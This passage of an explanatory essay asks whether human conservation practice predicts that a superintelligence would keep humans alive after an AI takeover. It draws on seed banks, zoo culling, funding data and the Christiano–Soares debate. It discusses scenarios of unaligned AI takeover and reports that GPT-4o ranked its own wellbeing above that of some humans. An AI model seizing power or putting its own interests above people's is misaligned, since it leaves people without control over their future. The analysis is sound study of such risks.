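# Disanalogies between human conservation practice and a superintelligence's treatment of humans

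## The conservation precedent and the prediction drawn from it

Conservation is the work people do to stop other species from dying out. Much of it happens where the species live, through nature reserves and hunting bans. Ex situ conservation keeps a species outside its habitat, as seeds, frozen cells or captive animals. People spend resources on conserving species that they dominate and mostly do not need. Some people take this conservation precedent as a sign that a much more powerful AI would preserve humans too.

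The AI in these arguments is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. It is also unaligned, which means that it acts on final aims that differ from those its makers intended. An AI takeover has already happened, meaning that one or more unaligned AIs have gained effectively all power over the world. What happens to people after that depends on the AI's aims. The hope that they survive rests on a weak preference, a concern so slight that an agent acts on it only when doing so requires giving up almost nothing. Even if people do survive, they may well be disempowered, without any real say over their future.

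### Three ways of keeping a species

A seed bank, or genebank, keeps seeds in cold storage. The best known is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, which holds backup copies of other genebanks' seeds. The seeds lie in sealed foil packets at −18 °C. According to Crop Trust's *Frequently asked questions about the Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, they stay viable for decades or centuries, in some cases for thousands of years, and the permafrost would protect them if the electricity failed. In June 2026 the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026) put the holdings at 1,401,285 samples. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reported that an October delivery added over 16,000 more from 21 genebanks. The vault costs about EUR 1 million a year to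 run, according to a figure from around 2020 in the *FAQ* of NordGen, the Nordic genebank that operates it.

The backup has already proved useful. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* lists withdrawals of about 116,000 samples between 2015 and 2019, nearly all by ICARDA, an international centre for dryland farming that had lost access to its genebank in Syria during the civil war. ICARDA has about 125,000 samples in the vault today.

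Svalbard is an awkward example of generosity, though, because it gives priority to food crops, which people need. Norway's spending on the vault looks more like insurance than concern for wheat. A better example is the Millennium Seed Bank in Sussex, run by the botanic gardens at Kew. *Biodiversity on ice* (Ireland, 2025) puts its holdings at 2.5 billion seeds from more than 40,000 species, including rare plants from Madagascar, small alpine plants from the Scottish mountains and some species that no longer grow in the wild. It is hard to see what most people would lose if a few thousand of these species disappeared.

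A frozen zoo is a similar store for animals, except that a thawed skin cell does not grow into an animal. The largest is in San Diego. Its staff take a tissue sample during a medical procedure or soon after an animal dies, grow the cells in a dish for some weeks, and store them in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. The San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance (2026) counts over 11,500 cell lines from more than 1,300 species and subspecies. Producing animals from these cells is slow. A Przewalski's horse foal cloned from cells frozen since 1980 was born in 2020. In a *Knowable* interview carried by Smithsonian Magazine, Oliver Ryder, a geneticist at the frozen zoo, described a longer route for the northern white rhinoceros, in which scientists would turn thawed skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs and sperm, and southern white rhinos would carry the embryos.

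When the pathologist Kurt Benirschke began the collection in 1975, he could do little with the cells except look at their chromosomes. Ireland, on a visit, noted a line still on the wall: "You must collect things for reasons you don't yet understand". Collecting for reasons not yet understood is a real motive for conservation that has little to do with sympathy for the animals, and an AI could have it without caring about anybody.

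Captive breeding means keeping living animals, managing who mates with whom, and releasing some of the young if all goes well. In *Modelling Genetic Benefits and Financial Costs of Integrating Biobanking*, Howell, Johnston and colleagues (2022) describe the case of North America's black-footed ferret. Its managers started with the last 18 wild animals, and over time inbreeding began to harm reproduction. Research costing US$4.2 million then developed a working method of inseminating captive females with frozen sperm from the founders, which restored some of the lost genetic diversity. The programme, which also used ordinary breeding, habitat restoration and pest control, has returned thousands of ferrets to the wild.

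Inbreeding is also why a programme cannot get by with a handful of animals. Geneticists track heterozygosity, roughly the share of an animal's genes that come in two different versions. Write H₀ for its level in the source population, Hₜ for its level after t generations in captivity, and Nₑ for the effective number of breeders, which is usually well below the head count. The standard model that Howell and colleagues apply to koalas then gives

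Hₜ / H₀ = (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

A common conservation target is to retain 90% of a population's genetic diversity for a hundred years, or 14 koala generations. That requires an effective population size (Nₑ) of about 67. In captive vertebrates Nₑ averages about three tenths of the head count, so the colony needs roughly 220 koalas. By this standard, a species is in decent genetic shape with a couple of hundred members in enclosures, which matters for claims that an AI would "keep" humans.

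### From ferrets to people

Written out in steps, the hopeful inference goes like this:

1. People dominate other species and could let most of them die out.
2. People care about those species slightly.
3. They therefore keep many of them, at small cost.
4. A superintelligence that has taken over may care about humans slightly.
5. Keeping humans would cost it little.
6. So it may keep them.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about history, and they hold up reasonably well as long as "many" is not taken to mean "most". The same San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance release that reports the frozen cell lines also cites more than a million species at risk of extinction and a 73 percent fall in monitored wildlife populations over fifty years. People preserve some species on purpose, but they destroy species on a larger scale, mostly as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Anyone who uses human conduct to predict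 an AI's has to consider both the preservation and the destruction.

The "therefore" in step 3 is a causal claim that species are preserved because people care slightly about them and preserving them takes few resources. If conservation also depends on something else, such as courts or voters, then an AI could care slightly about humans and need few resources to preserve them, and humans might still not survive.

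The best-known critics attack step 4. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an entry on this hope, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*. Its main objection is that an AI will probably end up with strange desires of its own, and that the human wish to preserve nature is one more oddity of human psychology, which there is no particular reason to expect in a machine. The entry adds that in the unlikely case that an AI did acquire such a wish, it might be mixed with the AI's other values, as it is in people. Few people would insist on keeping the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living flesh, exactly as it is if they could easily re-engineer it. An AI might find some human states of mind just as objectionable and edit them out.

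The fallback objection seems stronger than the main one, at least against the argument as written above. Step 4 is only that an AI *may* care slightly. Refuting it requires showing that even a trace of concern for humans is very unlikely in an AI, which is much harder than showing that the human wish to preserve nature is a quirk.

### Christiano's argument from kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument against Soares and Yudkowsky in 2023. His version relies on kindness rather than seed banks. By kindness he means caring, even slightly, that existing weaker agents get what they want. For example, he argues that people care a little about actual cows getting what cows want, and don't just like the look of cows, a taste that a well-designed cow-shaped object might satisfy better. People still kill cows because they gain something from it, but Christiano thinks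 they would not do so for an arbitrarily small gain.

He thinks it is a safe guess that humanity as a whole would devote well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. The people he was arguing with seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would fall below one part in a trillion. But humans, the only species of intelligent agent anyone has observed, are by his estimate at least a million times kinder than that. To be so sure that AIs will have so little kindness, one needs a good account of what makes humans unusual.

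Christiano doubts that natural selection, or the training process for AIs, could supply that account. He argues that devoting a trillionth of one's resources to others is too small a disadvantage for selection to eliminate, so whether a mind has that much kindness depends on accidents in how it formed. The messier its preferences are, the more likely it is that some small part of them is kind. AI developers also train their systems to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and to appear kind.

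Yudkowsky had listed accidents in the human past that made people kind, such as needing to trade favours, using empathy to model one another, and having certain religions. In his view aliens were unlikely to repeat that history and machines almost certain not to. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from this list. If many separate factors each add a little kindness, then other kinds of mind will probably have some such factors of their own, and the sum of many small contributions varies less from case to case than the effect of a single accident. This is a good reply to a claim of near-certainty, but it doesn't establish any particular probability of kindness, and Christiano didn't claim that it did. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%. He also gave some weight to an opposing argument. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly unintelligent,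 whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and training it for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious liability would eventually remove that kindness.

Soares conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying weak agents' preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would do it in precisely the right way. It could give people what they wished for, and most of them could be ruined by it. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. On this view, people who help the weak tend to steer them towards what the helpers like.

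The ferret programme supports him to some extent, since its managers arrange matings for genetic variety, whatever a given ferret might prefer. The seeds stored in Svalbard have no preferences at all. Ex situ conservation is good evidence that people want certain *kinds* of thing to go on existing, but much weaker evidence that they want individual creatures to have what those creatures want, and Christiano's argument depends on the second claim. A reader could therefore accept either the conservation precedent or the argument from kindness and reject the other.

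### Which differences count

Any two situations differ in countless ways, so listing the differences between an AI and a person, or between a human and a ferret, proves nothing until someone says which of them matter.

Philosophers of science have a fairly settled way of sorting disanalogies. Mary Hesse, writing in the 1960s, pictured an analogy as two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the case in question. The rows show which features the two cases share or fail to share, and each column shows how the features of one case are related, above all which of them cause which. Shared features support a prediction only if they produce the outcome in the familiar case, and a known difference in one of those causes puts the prediction in doubt. Paul Bartha, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on analogical reasoning, proposes a similar test in two stages. Whoever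 draws the analogy should first explain how the outcome comes about in the familiar case, then check whether anything known about the new case stops the same connection from holding there.

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that bears on whether what happened in one will happen in the other. AIs run on silicon chips and people on living cells, but that difference would matter only if someone could show that it affects a cause of the outcome, for instance that nothing built from silicon can care about anything. Norwegian legislators paid for the seed vault because they had a reason to and had the money, and what their brains are made of plays no part in that explanation. People who bring up silicon often mean that evolution shaped human motives, while a training process shapes an AI's. That is a separate difference which does bear on a cause, and it should be argued separately.

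The threat of a lawsuit can protect a species from humans, but nobody can sue a superintelligence after a takeover. For example, a developer who wants to drain a marsh where a rare frog lives might leave it alone partly because a court would stop the work. How much the loss of this threat weakens the prediction depends on how much the frog's survival depended on it. If the developer was fond of frogs and would have spared the marsh anyway, the loss changes little. If only the court prevented the work, the frog's survival is evidence of the effect of human law rather than of human concern. A practical test for any such factor is whether the species would still survive in the human case without it.

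Some differences that pass this test, such as the missing courts, weaken the prediction that humans survive. Others strengthen it. A superintelligence might come to control cosmic resources, meaning all the matter and energy that an expanding civilization could eventually reach. Supporting one planet's people would then take a far smaller share of its resources than protecting ferrets takes of a wildlife agency's. Still other differences barely change the odds that humans are "kept" but change what keeping them would mean. An AI that could store human cells or redesign human minds might keep humanity in a form that few people would call survival.

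A single difference between humans and a superintelligence can affect the prediction in more than one way. Greater technical ability makes it easier for an AI to leave people as they are, but also easier to replace them with something it likes better.

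## Which species people care about, and what they keep of them

If human concern is a large part of what keeps other species alive, then which species get help gives some idea of what that concern is like. People favour a small number of animals, most of them large. They usually protect a population and its genes, so they can save a species while killing healthy members of it. A superintelligence whose concern for humans worked the same way might not protect humans at all, or might keep so few that almost nobody alive today would benefit.

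### Where conservation money goes

Guénard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, compiled about 14,600 conservation projects from 1992 to 2016, worth just under US$2 billion in total. They compared the species that received money with their status on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of extinction risk. About 6% of species listed as threatened had received any support, while 29% of the money went to species of "least concern", the safest category on the list.

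Vertebrates received 82.9% of the total funding, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. Plants and invertebrates got 6.6% each, and fungi and algae less than 0.2%. Amphibians make up roughly a quarter of threatened vertebrates but received under 3% of the money, according to Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many*, and just 47 species received nearly 40% of the funding for single-species projects. Seven species of sea turtle received 87% of the reptile funding, although more than a thousand lizard and snake species are threatened. Guénard, quoted in HKU's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), thinks funders choose species by "charisma". A few months later, the same team calculated in *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation* (Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues, 2025) that elephant research alone had received more than US$73.5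 million, more than all 12,000 reptile species combined.

The 6% figure is lower than the share of threatened species that get any protection. Hughes and colleagues say it is based on about 8,400 projects, which is close to the number that dealt with a single species. A frog that lives in a national park gets some protection from the park even if no grant mentions the frog. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* counts protection more broadly and finds that 58.7% of threatened species in the animal groups that the Red List covers comprehensively have at least one documented conservation action in place.

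People have tried to save perhaps one in seventeen threatened species, while more than half of the threatened animal species in well-studied groups get some form of help. The lower figure better reflects concern for particular species. Humans could benefit from the broader kind of protection only if an AI wanted to leave the Earth's surface alone for some reason other than concern for humans, and humans happened to live there.

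Human conservation practice sets a rather discouraging precedent for a dominated species picked at random, but an excellent one for pandas. Whether an AI would treat humans as people treat pandas depends on what makes a species appealing to people and whether the same features would appeal to an AI.

### Resemblance

People find a species more appealing if it looks a bit like a person. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019, *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*) surveyed 3,500 raters online using photographs of 52 species, from mammals to fungi and plants. Each rater saw 22 random pairs. The researchers measured empathy by asking some raters to choose the organism whose feelings they could better understand, and compassion by asking others to choose the one they would save from death first. A species' score was the probability that raters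 would choose it over another species drawn at random.

Empathy scores ran from 0.91 down to 0.12, and compassion scores from 0.79 to 0.08. Both were lower for species whose ancestors split from ours longer ago, but levelled off at about 600 million years, beyond which raters were about equally indifferent to every species. The two scores mostly moved together (the correlation was 0.87), with a few exceptions. Raters gave the tick far less compassion than its place on the tree of life would predict, so little that the researchers wondered whether raters felt antipathy towards it. The oak did much better than other plants. The great white shark received much more compassion than its empathy score would predict, although it is dangerous too.

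People in the survey had to choose between two pictures, so their answers show which species they would save first but not how much they would give up to save either. The hope of human survival under an unaligned AI depends on that amount.

Miralles and colleagues suggest that people respond not to ancestry itself but to visible features they share with an animal, such as a head at the front end, and that these features trigger the responses people normally have to one another. Shared ancestry is only a rough guide to how many such features there are. The funding data fit this explanation better than a simple preference for relatives. Birds and lizards are equally distant relatives of ours, since their ancestors split from ours at the same time, but birds get far more money.

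A superintelligence has no common ancestor with humans, so if ancestry mattered in itself, humans would matter no more to it than fungi. If resemblance matters instead, humans might fare better, since an AI that had learned to reason in human languages might find them more familiar than anything else in nature. But resemblance leads people to care about animals because they already care about other people, and some of that care extends to animals that look or act like them. An AI would need some comparable care to start with, perhaps for other AIs, before its resemblance to humans could lead it to care about them.

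### Species people would rather be without

A few species are candidates for intentional extinction. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, published in *Science*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked when it could be right to wipe out a species. The paper, which came out of a workshop of ethicists, ecologists and other researchers, considers three cases.

The leading candidate for deliberate extinction is the New World screwworm, a flesh-eating fly that Yudkowsky and Soares also use as an example. Governments removed it from North America by rearing huge numbers of the flies, sterilising them with radiation and dropping them from planes. Wild females that mate with the sterile males produce no offspring. A genetically modified strain whose female larvae die without an antibiotic would make this cheaper, and could make eradication feasible across South America too. The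 fly causes terrible suffering, and its disappearance from North America did no known ecological damage. Most of the paper's authors find the argument for full extinction compelling.

The malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* does far more harm, but the group takes no position on eliminating it, because people could eliminate malaria by eliminating the parasite instead. Bed nets and vaccines would help, and so might a gene drive (a genetic change that spreads through nearly all of an animal's offspring) that left the mosquito alive but unable to carry the parasite. Many people would like to clear islands of the rats and mice that threaten birds there, but neither the group nor any other commentator it knows of would accept a method with a real risk of killing off the whole species.

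People seem to want a very strong reason before they deliberately exterminate a species, surprisingly even when the species is a rat, yet they let thousands of others disappear without anybody making a decision. How far this reluctance would help humans depends on how an AI would come to kill them. An AI with human scruples might hold back if it had to choose to exterminate people. If people would die because its factories had heated or poisoned the planet, the closer precedent is how people treat the 94% of threatened species that nobody funds.

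Kaebnick and colleagues define full extinction as eradication everywhere except in ex situ holding facilities. By this definition, screwworms could be extinct while a few still lived in a laboratory. An AI could make humanity extinct in the same sense and still keep some humans.

### Saving the species, killing the animal

On 29 July 2025 the zoo in Nuremberg killed twelve healthy Guinea baboons. It had 43 in an enclosure designed for 25, and the crowding led to fights and bite wounds. In *Baboon Population Management*, Nuremberg Zoo says it had found places elsewhere for only 16 since 2011. Contraception had left females permanently infertile, so the staff stopped using it. They refused to sterilise the whole group because wild Guinea baboons are declining and European zoos want a breeding reserve. Staff and outside scientists drew up decision trees for choosing which animals to remove,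 based on age, sex and fitness. The zoo kept some tissue and bones for research and fed the meat to its lions and tigers, among other animals.

The zoo did care about baboons. Its staff wanted the animals to be able to mate and raise young, and turned down homes they thought unsuitable. They killed the twelve because they wanted a healthy breeding group in a limited space.

Some researchers want zoos to cull more animals. University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos* reports a 2024 policy statement, led by the veterinarian Marcus Clauss, which argues that contraception leaves zoos with ageing animals that can no longer sustain their numbers. Clauss and his co-authors recommend letting animals breed and killing the surplus. European zoos had already been culling for about 30 years when Dell'Amore (2014) wrote about the Copenhagen zoo official who had put down a giraffe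 and four lions.

Sometimes people kill one species for the sake of another. During the twentieth century, barred owls spread from eastern North America to the Pacific coast, where they crowd out the threatened northern spotted owl. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years, and in October 2025 the Senate voted down a resolution to cancel it. The barred owls are behaving as owls normally do, but they are numerous and endanger a rarer species. An AI with a conservationist's concern for species in general might see humans in much the same way.

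The black-footed ferret that matters most to the species' genetic future had been dead for decades when she was cloned. Until 2024 every ferret in the breeding programme descended from seven founders. Willa, a female who died in 1988, had no descendants, but the frozen zoo in San Diego kept her cells. Her genome held nearly three times the diversity of the living population. Revive & Restore's *Black-Footed Ferret Genetic Rescue* describes how the organisation and its partners produced three clones of her. The first, Elizabeth Ann, developed a uterine disorder and could not breed. Another, Antonia, had two surviving young in 2024, which made Willa the eighth founder. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* reported twelve more births in this line in 2025 and the deaths of two of the three clones.

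This was a success for the species but did not help Willa. If an AI stored a person's cells and grew a clone from them decades later, the clone would be a new person with the same genes, much like a twin born late, and the original person would still be dead.

People also care about individual animals. Many were angry about the baboons, and a sanctuary in Wales was among those discussed as a home for them. A study summarised in Faunalytics' *Do Zoos Value Animals As Individuals?* found that zoo officials tried to respect animals' preferences where they could, but justified breeding and culling by goals for the species. When the interests of an individual animal and its species conflict, conservationists usually put the species first. Pet owners would put the individual first, since few people keep a dog in order to preserve dogs.

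### How many humans would count as keeping humanity

An AI that cared about humanity the way a conservation agency cares about a species might keep very few people. Geneticists often use an effective population size of 500 as the threshold above which an isolated population can keep its capacity to evolve indefinitely. The parties to the UN's biodiversity convention adopted this threshold as an official indicator in 2022, according to Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026) in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*. There are about 8.3 billion people, so 500 would be 6 in every 100 million.

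The head count would have to be higher, because some individuals leave many more young than others. Mergeay and colleagues mention a horse breed of nearly 700 animals with an effective size of about two dozen, because breeders kept using the same few stallions. *Dealing With the Complexity of Effective Population Size in Conservation Practice* gives a tenth of the head count as a rule of thumb for effective size when there are no genetic data. By that rule, an effective size of 500 requires 5,000 people, or 6 in 10 million. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* notes that some researchers want to double the threshold of 500.

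A keeper who controlled reproduction could manage with fewer people. If N is the head count and V is the variance in how many offspring each parent leaves, a standard approximation for the effective size is

Nₑ = 4(N − 2) / (V + 2)

If the keeper made sure that every person left exactly two children, V would be zero and the formula would give an effective size of 2N − 4, so 252 people would be enough to reach 500.

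A less ambitious keeper could apply the koala target of retaining 90% of genetic diversity for a century, which is only about four human generations. Solving (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))⁴ = 0.9 gives an effective population size of 19. At the usual ratio of effective to actual population size for captive vertebrates, this means a colony of about 64 people.

These numbers are minimums, and conservationists use minimums because money and space are short. Nobody running the ferret programme would object to a million ferrets. An AI with cosmic resources wouldn't face the same shortage, so it might keep far more people than genetic health required. But if it cared only about the species, it would have little reason to. A few thousand people would be enough to secure the species, and the other 8.3 billion would add almost nothing to what the AI cared about. They would survive only if the AI also cared about individuals,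 or if sparing them required giving up so little that even a very small reason was enough.

An AI could therefore preserve humanity even if more than 99.9999% of people died. Anyone who uses conservation to argue that an AI would spare *us* needs evidence of concern for individuals, and most conservation does not provide it.

### Would an AI's concern be mixed with other tastes?

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the human drive to preserve nature "spotty". The drive loses when it conflicts with other goals, though better technology might remove those conflicts. But they also object that people want to preserve the parts of nature that please them on other grounds. Pandas have many defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little notice. Data from Guénard and colleagues support this point.

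This mixture of tastes is behind their warning that an AI might edit the people it kept, perhaps by removing music or loneliness.

There are early signs of such editing in conservation. Revive & Restore is looking for ways to give ferrets heritable resistance to plague so they no longer need vaccines. The mosquito that can't carry malaria would be another edited species. Plague resistance would protect ferrets from a disease that kills them, but the change to the mosquito would benefit only people. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the second kind of editing, which people have so far mostly considered for species that harm them. It is hard to say how often people would do it to species they liked if it were easy, but dog breeding is not an encouraging example.

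An AI that likes humans might still replace them. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another entry in the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The horses that remained were still useful or were loved by their owners. The number would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride. This argument applies better to an AI that likes human traits, since it could probably make something it liked more, than to one that cares about the particular people who exist, since someone who loves an old horse doesn't usually want to trade it for a better one.

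### Granting wishes or improving the wisher

Christiano's kindness is meant to be of this second sort. Soares would rather teach fish about friendship than grant their wishes, and he guessed that people would treat a young alien civilisation the same way, instead of fulfilling its desires or leaving it alone to mature. Very small amounts of kindness therefore didn't reassure him. An agent may decline to devote even a trillionth of its resources to a goal if a similar goal that it likes better would take the same amount. Instead of giving creatures what they want, it might turn them into something finer.

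Soares also worried that creatures' preferences may not be very consistent, and that they might agree to every step of a process whose outcome they would have hated at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they hold at the time.

Christiano thought this made helping sound much harder than it is. When ordinary people try to help somebody and find that the help is unwelcome, they try something else. He granted that some utilitarians might "help" a species in a way its members considered as bad as murder, but he thought this was peculiar to utilitarians. Most people would ask the creatures, learn that they would rather not die, and leave them alive. An AI doesn't need a full theory of human good to do the same.

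Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about survival, because "don't kill us" is a simple wish that nearly everyone has. Soares's objection still has force when it comes to what sort of life would follow. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates the difficulty by imagining humans who serve ants. In one version, the humans may do only things that ants could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, so the colonies collapse. In another version, a council decides what the ants would want if they knew what humans know, and engineers end up accelerating ants to near the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that any version is fully satisfactory. Consulting the weaker party works for choices it can understand, including whether to be killed,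 but not for those that only the stronger party can see.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection. He suspected that kindness towards whoever happens to exist would not survive much reflection. He could imagine concluding that it was kinder to give beings alive in 2022 no special weight over beings that could exist instead. An AI with some concern for humanlike things might care about an ideal version of them, which actual people would match poorly. Christiano replied that this is a prediction about what people would value if they thought for a long time. He didn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures in that way, and expected that most people wouldn't believe it of themselves either.

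Habryka's prediction is hard to test. Perhaps the closest evidence from conservation is that some zoo researchers who have thought hard about populations favour killing more healthy animals, while much of the public still cares about the individual giraffe. This is weak evidence, because it is only one case and the researchers' job is to manage populations.

Talking to Christiano made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an unaligned AI would preserve existing people but warp them in some direction it preferred. He had previously expected it simply to kill them.

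### Is human kindness a fluke?

All this assumes that an AI might have some concern to begin with. Christiano's reply to the charge that human kindness is a fluke, that its many separate causes tend to average out, can be put in numbers. Suppose a mind's kindness is the sum of k independent factors, each with mean m and standard deviation s across the minds that might arise. Then the spread of the total, relative to its mean, is

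(s/m) / √k

If s equals m, the relative spread is 100% with one factor and 32% with ten. A mind with almost no kindness is therefore much rarer when there are ten factors.

The averaging depends on the factors being independent, however, and it is doubtful that they are. Several of the causes that Yudkowsky listed, such as trading favours and allying with whoever lives nearby, come from descent from social animals that lived in small groups. An AI lacks that whole history at once. If each pair of factors has a correlation of ρ, the relative spread becomes

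(s/m) √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

and with ten factors and ρ = 0.5 it is 74%, so most of the reassurance has gone. The causes that Christiano suggested for AIs are related to one another too, since they all come from the same developers and the same training. If that training gives an AI only the appearance of kindness, several of them fail together.

He had a better answer to another version of the charge, that every species expects its own quirks to turn up elsewhere. The charge would be fair against someone who argued that AIs will like art because humans do, since people pick art as the example only because they happen to like it. But any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would spare it, so people aren't asking about kindness because they happen to have some. The human case is therefore a fair sample, but it is only one case.

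### Training on human writing

Developers make language models mainly from human writing, then train them further to be helpful and considerate. If a superintelligence grows out of such systems, it will have started as an imitation of the species whose fate it decides. This is one of the clearer differences from conservation in humanity's favour, because animals such as pandas had no part in forming the minds of the people who protect them.

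The AI would therefore know in great detail what people want without being told. This addresses the fear that it would hurt people through ignorance, but Soares never relied on that fear. He accepted that an AI could work out what properly helping humans would involve, but doubted that it would care about helping them in that way. Its knowledge of what people want would also be useful for manipulating them.

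Imitation matters more, because it could pass on the caring as well as the knowledge. But human writing contains the whole range of human attitudes to weaker beings, including the view that animals are food. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked 17 language models whether each of a set of statements, all of which put animals' interests below those of humans, was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average the models correctly classified 86% of the statements as speciesist, but they called far fewer of them morally wrong. The highest share for any model was 53%, and three versions of Claude Sonnet called 30%, 19% and 21% wrong. Using animals for fur drew the most condemnation, at 49%.

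The models had mostly picked up the ordinary human view that a stronger species may use a weaker one for many purposes. It would be alarming if a superintelligence generalised this into a principle that the strong may use the weak, and counted itself as the stronger party. But it could just as well learn the narrower principle that *humans* matter more than other species, which would favour humans. The test can't distinguish between these principles because humans are the stronger party in all of its statements.

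*Utility Engineering* (2025) is more relevant to the question because it measured how models weigh people against AIs. The researchers had models compare outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in a given country. They then fitted a curve in which value rises with the logarithm of the number, and used it to calculate exchange rates between goods. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued its own wellbeing above that of an average middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

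As far as anyone knows, nobody trained GPT-4o to want that ordering, so it illustrates how training can produce odd preferences. It is less gloomy as evidence about human survival than it looks, because an exchange rate between AIs and humans exists only if humans have some value, and a weak preference for their survival requires only that. A being could rank itself above a million people and still spare them all if doing so took almost none of its resources.

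Neither set of results is strong evidence. Forced choices produce a ranking even when the chooser barely cares, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from what it does when it has something to gain. The models tested are also old. A more useful experiment would offer a current model something it reliably works for, where accepting would leave people who can't affect the outcome slightly worse off, and find how small the gain has to be before the model turns it down.

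Any traces of kindness a model picks up from human writing would have to survive further training, which Christiano conceded could remove them. A superintelligence may also revise its own aims as it gets better at reasoning about them. If it has many conflicting preferences, it could settle into a stable set that keeps some and drops others, and nobody knows how to predict which. Human experience offers little evidence about how this process ends, because people rarely live long enough or change themselves thoroughly enough to complete it.

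## How many agents, laws and public pressure produce conservation

Roughly four in five Americans support the Endangered Species Act, the main American law against extinction. *Support for the U.S. Endangered Species Act over time and space* (Bruskotter et al., 2018) found that this share had hardly moved in about two decades. The general level of concern therefore can't explain why, over much the same period, the government protected some species, removed that protection and then restored it.

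Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973 with no votes against it in the Senate and only four in the House. Legislators were voting to save endangered species in general, and few of them can have known which species the law would protect or which projects those species would obstruct. The Fish and Wildlife Service applies the law on land and in fresh water, and the National Marine Fisheries Service applies it at sea.

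### One lizard, 1982 to 2026

The dunes sagebrush lizard is a few inches long and lives only among oak-covered sand dunes in south-eastern New Mexico and west Texas. The dunes lie above the Permian Basin, the most productive oil field in the United States.

The process begins with an assessment, and by 1982 government biologists had marked the lizard as a possible candidate for protection. The degree of threat is the only legal ground for listing a species, so their judgment should have settled the matter. But the Service had more candidates than staff, and mostly through inertia it made no proposal to list this one for twenty years.

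Anyone may petition the Service to list a species. The Service then has 90 days to decide whether the petition has merit, and a year from receiving it to decide whether the species deserves listing. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that often sues the government, petitioned for the lizard in 2002. The Service agreed that the lizard deserved protection but put other species ahead of it, which the Act allows.

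In 2010 the Service finally proposed to list the lizard as endangered. Oil companies and Texas politicians fought the proposal. The Service withdrew it in 2012, citing voluntary agreements in which companies and landowners promised to limit damage to the dunes. Conservation groups challenged the withdrawal in court and lost. A few years later, mining companies moved into the Texas dunes to dig sand for fracking.

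The Center petitioned again in 2018, with Defenders of Wildlife. The Service missed its deadline, the Center sued in 2022, and a settlement set a new one. The Service listed the lizard in May 2024, forty-two years after its biologists first raised the possibility.

Deadline suits like this one involve little argument. GAO's *Environmental Litigation*, a review by the audit office of Congress, covers suits filed in fiscal years 2005 to 2015, which involved 1,441 species. Most of the suits were about overdue findings on petitions. The majority ended in settlements that set a new schedule, since officials could hardly dispute that they had missed the date. A judge in such a case doesn't have to care about lizards or decide whether they are in danger.

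After a species is listed, the law limits how its habitat can be used. Federal agencies must make sure that nothing they fund, permit or carry out is likely to jeopardise a listed species or destroy its "critical habitat", which the Service maps. Private citizens may not "take" an endangered animal, a term that covers killing, harming and capturing. Landowners and industry resist most at this stage, because the limits can cost them money. The Service listed the lizard without having mapped any critical habitat for it, and Texas sued within months to overturn the listing.

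Recovery also takes money, which Congress controls. A legislator with nothing against a species may still prefer to spend the money on something else. Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina (2007), in *The effectiveness of the US endangered species act*, compared listed species with similar unlisted ones. Listing helped when substantial government money came with it, but species listed without that money did worse than the unlisted ones, possibly because some landowners clear habitat before the restrictions apply to them.

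The lizard's recovery never got far. Law360's *Texas Judge OKs Deal Cutting Lizard's ESA Listing* reports a settlement in which the Service agreed to scrap the 2024 listing, despite protests from the group that had sought the listing. A federal judge approved the deal in July 2026. A new administration had taken over the Service since the listing, and it was willing to give Texas what the previous one had refused.

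### What the petitioners and their lawsuits add

Critics of citizen petitions argue that the agency's scientists should set priorities without outsiders' lawsuits taking up their time. Biologist Berry Brosi and law professor Eric Biber tested this complaint in 2012. They explained in The Conversation that if the critics were right, species that citizens had pushed for would be less threatened than those the agency chose itself, and more likely to interfere with development.

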